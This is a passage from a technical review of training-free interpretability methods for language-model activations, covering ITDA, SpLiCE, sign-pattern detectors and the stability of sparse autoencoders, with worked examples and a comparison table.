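Testing whether a model uses features that only iteration recovers requires interventions. The simplest is to subtract such a feature's contribution from an activation, run the remaining layers and check whether the output changes as the feature's interpretation predicts. A change in the output would not be enough to show that the model uses the feature. Subtracting almost any direction alters the weighted sums that the next neurons compute, so the same change might come through other features that overlap with the subtracted one.

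In a better test, researchers would use one dictionary throughout and fit the best one-step reader they can for a feature. They would then make one set of edits to the activations that changes the iterative solver's value for the feature but not the one-step reading, and another that changes the reading but not the solver's value. If the model's output follows the solver's value, later layers are decoding the feature in a way that one step can't. If it follows the one-step reading, the objection is right about that feature. Repeating the measurement after each later layer would show how many steps the decoding takes.

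Fading the orange to black lowers green's true value from 1/2 to 0, while its one-step reading Aᵀy stays at zero. This fades red too, so the researchers would also have to fade red alone and compare the results.

Vompa's comparison of encoders on Qwen3-4B partly tests whether the model uses features that need iterative recovery. Matching pursuit preserved the model's performance best. But he replaced whole activations, so the result doesn't show whether matching pursuit recovered new features that the model uses or only measured the same ones more accurately.

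In a real model, the dictionary is also an estimate, and a feature that appears only after many iterations may be an artefact of errors in the dictionary's directions. A safer first experiment would use a small transformer trained on known features, with so many active at once that no linear map can recover them all. If this transformer solves its task and passes the test, trained networks can learn to decode iteratively. Making the same edits to a language model would then show whether it also decodes iteratively.

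Researchers who accept the objection can still use an iterative method to find the dictionary. They can then fit a one-step reader to each feature and set aside any feature that its reader can't recover.

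## What training-free methods can and cannot express

Training-free methods, which use no gradient descent on learned parameters, can produce a dictionary and decode activations with one. To represent features in superposition, a method has to return more than d directions and distinguish features that are active together. The directions also have to match the model's features, which is much harder to check.

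### Directions from eigenvectors and averages

Shi and colleagues note that principal component analysis, factor analysis and conventional independent component analysis return at most d directions. This limit applies to each matrix decomposed, not to the whole dataset. K-SVD and SPORADIC can collect more than d directions in total because they compute singular vectors or eigenvectors for many different groups of activations. Tensor methods can get more than d from a single decomposition, but they need a lot of memory and data.

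With labelled examples, averaging is enough. Suppose feature i is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability pᵢ. The average activation on inputs with the feature, minus the average on all inputs, is

E[y | xᵢ = 1] − E[y] = (1 − pᵢ)aᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (E[xⱼ | xᵢ = 1] − E[xⱼ])aⱼ

If feature i is uncorrelated with the others, the sum is zero and the difference points exactly along aᵢ. This works for any number of features, however much their directions overlap. But if "dog" never occurs without "animal" and both are rare, the difference for "dog" is close to the "dog" direction plus the "animal" direction, the same error as in the tensor method.

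Shi and colleagues describe how Makelov and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary from such differences for a task in which GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Reconstructions from this dictionary preserved the model's behaviour on the task, and removing the dictionary's part of the activation disrupted it. Editing two features had much the same effect as substituting the activation from a different input. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did worse on every test, although the researchers had tuned them less. However, averaging cannot find a feature that nobody has labelled.

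### Dictionaries fixed in advance

A list of words can supply both the directions and their names. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) uses such a list to explain CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space. The dictionary consists of CLIP's vectors for a vocabulary of concepts, and SpLiCE solves an L1-penalised problem to express each image's vector as a combination of a few of them. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes SpLiCE as primarily a method of interpretation, which leaves CLIP unchanged.

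*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies SpLiCE to vectors that represent places on Earth. It also states the problem that the L1 penalty approximates, which is to find the non-negative code with the fewest active concepts that keeps the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original vector at or above 1 − ε. The dictionary can have far more than d entries.

Even the best solution to the penalised problem can be wrong if a feature is missing from the dictionary. If the dictionary contains only green and blue, a solver that allows negative values reproduces pure red exactly, as −1 of green and −1 of blue. A solver restricted to non-negative values returns no colour and leaves red in the residual.

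SpLiCE's vocabulary did much better than random and learned dictionaries on tasks that depend on meaning, such as classifying images and retrieving matching texts. But its reconstructions of CLIP's vectors often had no higher cosine similarity to the originals than reconstructions from random dictionaries.

A large random dictionary can reconstruct a substantial part of a vector by chance. With 10,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, we can select the 32 that have the largest absolute readings on an unrelated vector and refit their values by least squares. These 32 directions reproduce roughly 40% of the vector's squared length, a cosine of about 0.65. A moderately good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the right features.

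Other measures can also score a bad dictionary almost as high as a good one. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), as reported by Shi and colleagues, trained sparse autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or with the dictionary kept close to its random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and 0.69 on detecting known concepts from a single feature, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. But in the indirect-object task, an autoencoder with a random dictionary was much worse than trained ones at changing the model's answer through a few edits. Tests of specific interventions may therefore be better at detecting a bad dictionary.

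A more recent dictionary takes its directions from a language model's outputs. According to Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) computed a Jacobian-lens vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector measures how small changes in an activation affect the model's likelihood of producing that token now or later, averaged over many texts. Computing these vectors requires derivatives of the model but no gradient descent. There are more vectors than dimensions, and a greedy solver expresses activations as sparse, non-negative combinations of them.

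The best 16 of these vectors typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in the direction of each concept tested. But swapping this part between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. A dictionary can therefore miss most of an activation and still contain what matters for a particular behaviour. Shi and colleagues caution that the report used proprietary models and that they found no independent replication.

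### ITDA's dictionary of stored activations

Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations, or ITDA, builds its dictionary from the activations themselves. Leask and colleagues start with the most frequent activations, then process the data as follows:

1. Decode the next activation by matching pursuit, using the current dictionary and a fixed number of steps.
2. Compute the squared reconstruction error.
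3. If the error exceeds a threshold τ, scale the activation to length one and add it to the dictionary.

They also remove duplicates, since similar activations in the same batch can all pass the test. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary, limited in size only by the number of activations processed. Each entry is labelled with the text and token that produced it.

Leask and colleagues report that building an ITDA dictionary takes about 1% of the time needed to train a sparse autoencoder. In one of their examples, on GPT-2 small, it took roughly 2 to 7% of the time, an average of 8 minutes compared with two to eight hours. ITDA also used about a million tokens instead of hundreds of millions.

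The method needs so little compute that one consumer graphics card was enough to build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, using a dataset of a million activations. The largest models with openly available sparse autoencoders at the time had 27 billion parameters.

They compared reconstructions by substituting them for a model's activations and measuring how much of its performance remained. A score of 1 means the replacement did not increase the loss, and 0 means it was as harmful as setting the activations to zero.

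| Model | ITDA compared with sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| Pythia models | generally better than ReLU autoencoders, worse than Top-K ones |
| Gemma-2-2B | substantially worse than the available autoencoders |

The sparse autoencoders had far more training data, but ITDA reached its best performance with 1.2 million tokens, so more data alone would probably not close the gap. On interpretability tests too, ITDA was often comparable to ReLU autoencoders and worse than newer types. Leask and colleagues urge strong caution about these tests because others designed them for sparse autoencoders. They left out two that did not suit ITDA. They don't recommend ITDA as a general replacement where good autoencoders are available.

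The paper also did not run the benchmarks on the large Llama models, because collecting enough activations would have taken too many resources. Its evidence for those models consists of example decompositions and three features that it describes as cherry-picked. One of these features came from the word "surprising" and responded most strongly to words such as "astounds" and "unbelievable".

### Whole activations as features

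Every ITDA direction is an entire activation. If several features are active on every input, none of these directions can be a single feature. If an activation contains 32 equally strong, nearly perpendicular features, its cosine with each is about 1/√32, or 0.18, which is an angle of about 80 degrees. If one feature is ten times as strong as the other 31, the activation's cosine with that feature rises to 0.87. ITDA can therefore find approximate directions for features that sometimes dominate an activation, but not for those that are always weak.

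Mixtures also make codes ambiguous. If the dictionary contains activations for four different pairs of features, then

(a₁ + a₂) + (a₃ + a₄) = (a₁ + a₃) + (a₂ + a₄)

An input with all four features has two equally sparse explanations. These four dictionary entries are linearly dependent, so the dictionary's spark is at most 4, and a code is guaranteed to be unique only if it has one active entry. This happens even if the underlying features have a much larger spark.

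Isolating one feature may require subtraction. For example,

a₁ = ½(a₁ + a₂) + ½(a₁ + a₃) − ½(a₂ + a₃)

so an input with one active feature needs three entries, one of them negative. The reconstruction is perfect, but none of the three labels names the feature correctly.

A stored activation can contribute to a decomposition because of the topic, wording or grammatical context of its source text, and its label doesn't show which. For example, Leask and colleagues used 40 stored activations to decompose an activation from a patent for a camera system, taken where the text mentions "obtaining information". The strongest contributor came from a text about electronic imaging. The fifth strongest came from a sentence about pregnancy that also mentions gathering information.

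Looking at the inputs with the highest readings doesn't fully solve this problem. The reading measures similarity to a whole stored activation, so the highest readings tend to come from inputs that share many of that activation's features. These inputs can look like a clear concept even if no single feature accounts for it. A single shared feature can also be hard to distinguish from chance overlap. If two activations each contain 32 equally strong features in random directions and share just one, their expected cosine is only 1/32, or about 0.03. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest reading from a dictionary of 18,000 activations that share no features with the input would typically be about 0.06.

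ITDA could recover individual features if each one appeared alone, or nearly alone, on some input. It would also have to store those activations, and although ITDA is deterministic, whether it stores them depends on the order in which they arrive. Let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular features, with two matching-pursuit steps and a threshold of 0.3. If the activations arrive as e₁, e₂ and e₁ + e₂, ITDA stores the first two and reconstructs the third exactly. If e₁ + e₂ arrives first and e₁ second, ITDA stores both. It then reconstructs e₂ from these two entries with an error of 0.25, which is below the threshold, so it doesn't store e₂.

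Whole activations are still useful for comparing models. Two models have different activation spaces, but we can check whether ITDA stored the same tokens from the same texts for both. Leask and colleagues divided the number of shared entries by the number that appear in either dictionary, then used this ratio to match layers between separately trained copies of GPT-2. Accuracy was 88% for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 medium, compared with 87% and 78% for the next best method. This comparison requires similar layers to produce similar selections, but the stored activations need not each be a feature.

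### Sign patterns over coordinates

In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla reads features from the signs of an activation's coordinates, without learning any directions. The method runs each token in the vocabulary through a model separately and records whether each activation coordinate is positive or negative. For a category such as animals, it then takes 50 example tokens and keeps the coordinates whose signs best separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. To test another activation, it counts how many of these coordinates have the expected sign.

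The method selects coordinates by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the category ranks above a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. If a coordinate is positive for 80% of animals and 30% of other tokens, its AUC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.75, just high enough for the method to keep it.

Across 175 categories and four language models, the combined detectors had average AUCs of 0.975 to 0.993. Untrained networks produced almost no usable coordinates, so the signs contain information the models learned. But a detector with a high AUC can still be imprecise when the category is rare. In a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, a detector that wrongly accepts 1% of non-members produces about 2,480 false positives for a category with 50 examples.

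The detectors also did better than individual features from a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 3-4B, with an average AUC of 0.952 against 0.824. This comparison favours the sign method, which uses labelled examples to combine many coordinates. A trained classifier that combined 20 autoencoder features scored 0.958. The test also used isolated tokens, while the autoencoder was trained on running text.

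In running text, the detectors' average AUC was between 0.72 and 0.86 on three models. Nalagatla also tested words with two meanings, such as "bat". Guessing would pick the right context 50% of the time. The detector scored the word higher in the context that matched its category in 77 to 80% of cases on three models, but in only 60% on the largest. The signs therefore identify tokens better than they distinguish a token's meanings in context.

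### Whether signs avoid interference

Nalagatla argues that features need not compete for space, because d coordinates allow 3ᵈ − 1 sign patterns. Each coordinate can be positive, negative or ignored, and the pattern that ignores all of them doesn't count. This formula counts the patterns one can define, not the features that can be active independently. For example, two coordinates give eight patterns but only four combinations of signs. "Both positive" is present exactly when "first positive" and "second positive" are, and "first positive" never occurs with "first negative".

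Suppose a feature uses n coordinates, and let the vector π contain their expected signs, with zeros elsewhere. The share of coordinates that agree is

1/2 + π · sign(y)/(2n)

The method is therefore one-pass decoding. It applies a simple nonlinearity to each coordinate, then a fixed linear map.

Taking signs can destroy information that a linear map would preserve. In the 32-feature dictionary, the Hadamard directions h₁ and h₂ are perpendicular, so a linear map can recover their strengths in 2h₁ + h₂ exactly, as 2 and 1. But every coordinate of 2h₁ has twice the magnitude of the corresponding coordinate of h₂, so the signs of the sum are those of h₁ alone. Replacing h₂ with any other Hadamard direction, or removing it, leaves the signs unchanged. Sign reading therefore fails on some inputs with only two active features, even though those features don't interfere in a linear decoder.

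Typical inputs with equally strong features are easier. Suppose 32 features are active in 2,560 dimensions, each with a random pattern of positive and negative entries of the same size. The sign of a coordinate agrees with a given active feature about 57% of the time and with an absent one 50% of the time. Over all coordinates, the agreement rate for an absent feature has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so the gap is about seven standard deviations. For the ordinary reading Aᵀy, the gap is about nine. In general, signs need about 1.57 (π/2) times as many dimensions for the same separation. They are subject to the same kind of interference as Aᵀy and also discard some of the signal.

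Nalagatla offers two further arguments that real models do not rely on geometric superposition. The first is that the signs of different coordinates are almost independent, with an average mutual information below 0.006 bits per pair. Superposition with many features also predicts this. Each feature affects both coordinates in a pair, but the effects of thousands of features mostly cancel. If 16,384 equally common features have random directions, two coordinates have a correlation of about 1/128, and the mutual information between their signs is only about 0.00002 bits.

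The second argument is that trained linear probes learn weights with the same signs as the detectors, which Nalagatla interprets as alignment with the coordinate axes. But a detector that uses hundreds of coordinates is a distributed direction with its weights rounded to −1, 0 or 1, and it is far from any single axis. For example, a detector with 900 weights of equal size has a cosine of magnitude 1/30 with each axis it uses. A probe would probably give a coordinate positive weight if category members are more often positive there.

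Rounding a direction to its signs also preserves much of it. A random direction in many dimensions has a cosine of about 0.80 with the vector of its signs, so sign detectors might work well even after a random rotation of the activation space. The experiments included random examples, random signs and untrained networks, but not a random rotation, so they do not show that the original coordinates are special.

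The interventions give stronger evidence that the patterns affect the models' outputs. Reversing a category's expected signs lowered the scores of its words by about 5 to 24 logits for most categories, while reversing the same number of random coordinates had much less effect. The reversal usually had to include at least 200 to 500 coordinates. This is a large change along a distributed direction, so it would probably also suppress a feature stored in superposition. Reversing one category's signs also affected other categories until Nalagatla excluded the coordinates the categories shared.

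Nalagatla also tested the method on small networks with known superposition. In the largest success, the signs were enough to detect 23 of 24 features in 20 dimensions, where detection meant an AUC above 0.7. That is only 1.2 features per dimension, and detection doesn't require the correct strengths. In the two networks with 20 dimensions, replacing all magnitudes with their average increased the reconstruction error by factors of 11 and 47.

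### Repeatable answers and correct answers

Many training-free methods are attractive because they give the same answer every time, which sparse autoencoders often don't. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than Top-K autoencoders, even at the same sparsity.

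Agreement may be much higher for smaller dictionaries. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 using autoencoders with 3,072 features each, in which 94% of the features in one autoencoder had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The studies used different models and may have used different matching rules, so dictionary size may not explain the whole difference.

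Two runs can disagree without either being wrong. If the model has more features than the dictionary can hold, each run may find a different selection of true features. The runs may also use different directions to describe the same subspace. For example, if activations are spread evenly around a circle in a plane, five evenly spaced directions describe them equally well after any rotation, so different seeds could return different sets.

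In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) find evidence for this second explanation. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a separately trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Yet the unstable features reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. In artificial data, the autoencoders recovered a known subspace even though the individual features within it changed with the random seed.

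A deterministic method would choose the same directions in such a subspace every time, but that would not make its choice more accurate. Shi and colleagues report an example from Brzozowski and Chung (2026). A type of autoencoder had appeared unusually stable, but all its runs started from the same deterministic dictionary, so they agreed perfectly before any training. When the runs started from independent points, training brought them no closer together than it did for other autoencoders.

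Training with different seeds can reveal that the data and the objective don't determine a single answer. A deterministic method has no seed to vary, but researchers can rerun it on different samples or reorder the data. For ITDA, reordering can reveal that an entry was included only because of what came before it. Even agreement across all these runs doesn't prove the answer is right, because every run may share the same bias. For example, a sparsity penalty can favour merging "dog" with "animal" whatever the seed.

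### Expressiveness of each method

In the table, "fixed in advance" means fixed before the method decodes a new activation. Any greedy or convex solver can compute the sparse codes unless the table specifies one. In either case, the solver must work for the dictionary and sparsity level used.

| Method | Maximum number of directions | Fixed in advance | Solved for each input | Conditions for recovering the features |
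|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | d | eigenvectors of the covariance | nothing; one linear map | perpendicular, uncorrelated features with different variances |
| Conventional independent component analysis | d | estimated directions | nothing; one linear map | no superposition; independent, non-Gaussian features |
| Averages of labelled examples | one per label | labels and average differences | sparse code | features uncorrelated with one another |
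| Fourier PCA | d(d + 1)/2 | directions from fourth-order tensors | sparse code | nearly independent, non-Gaussian features; linearly independent pair vectors; enough data and memory |
| SPORADIC | slightly above d log² d in the main theorem | directions from intersecting subspaces | sparse code | well-spread directions, uniformly random supports and symmetric values |
| K-SVD, including DB-KSVD | chosen by the user | dictionary from alternating updates | sparse code, usually greedy | no general guarantee, because the search is non-convex |
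| Word or token dictionary | one per word or token | entire dictionary | sparse code | dictionary contains the true directions of all active features |
| ITDA | one per activation processed | stored activations | matching pursuit | each feature occurs almost alone on a stored input, and the stored mixtures don't displace it |
| Bag of Dims | 3ᵈ − 1 patterns, which cannot all vary independently | coordinates and expected signs | nothing; one count per feature | few active features of similar strength, with well-separated patterns; detects presence, not exact values |
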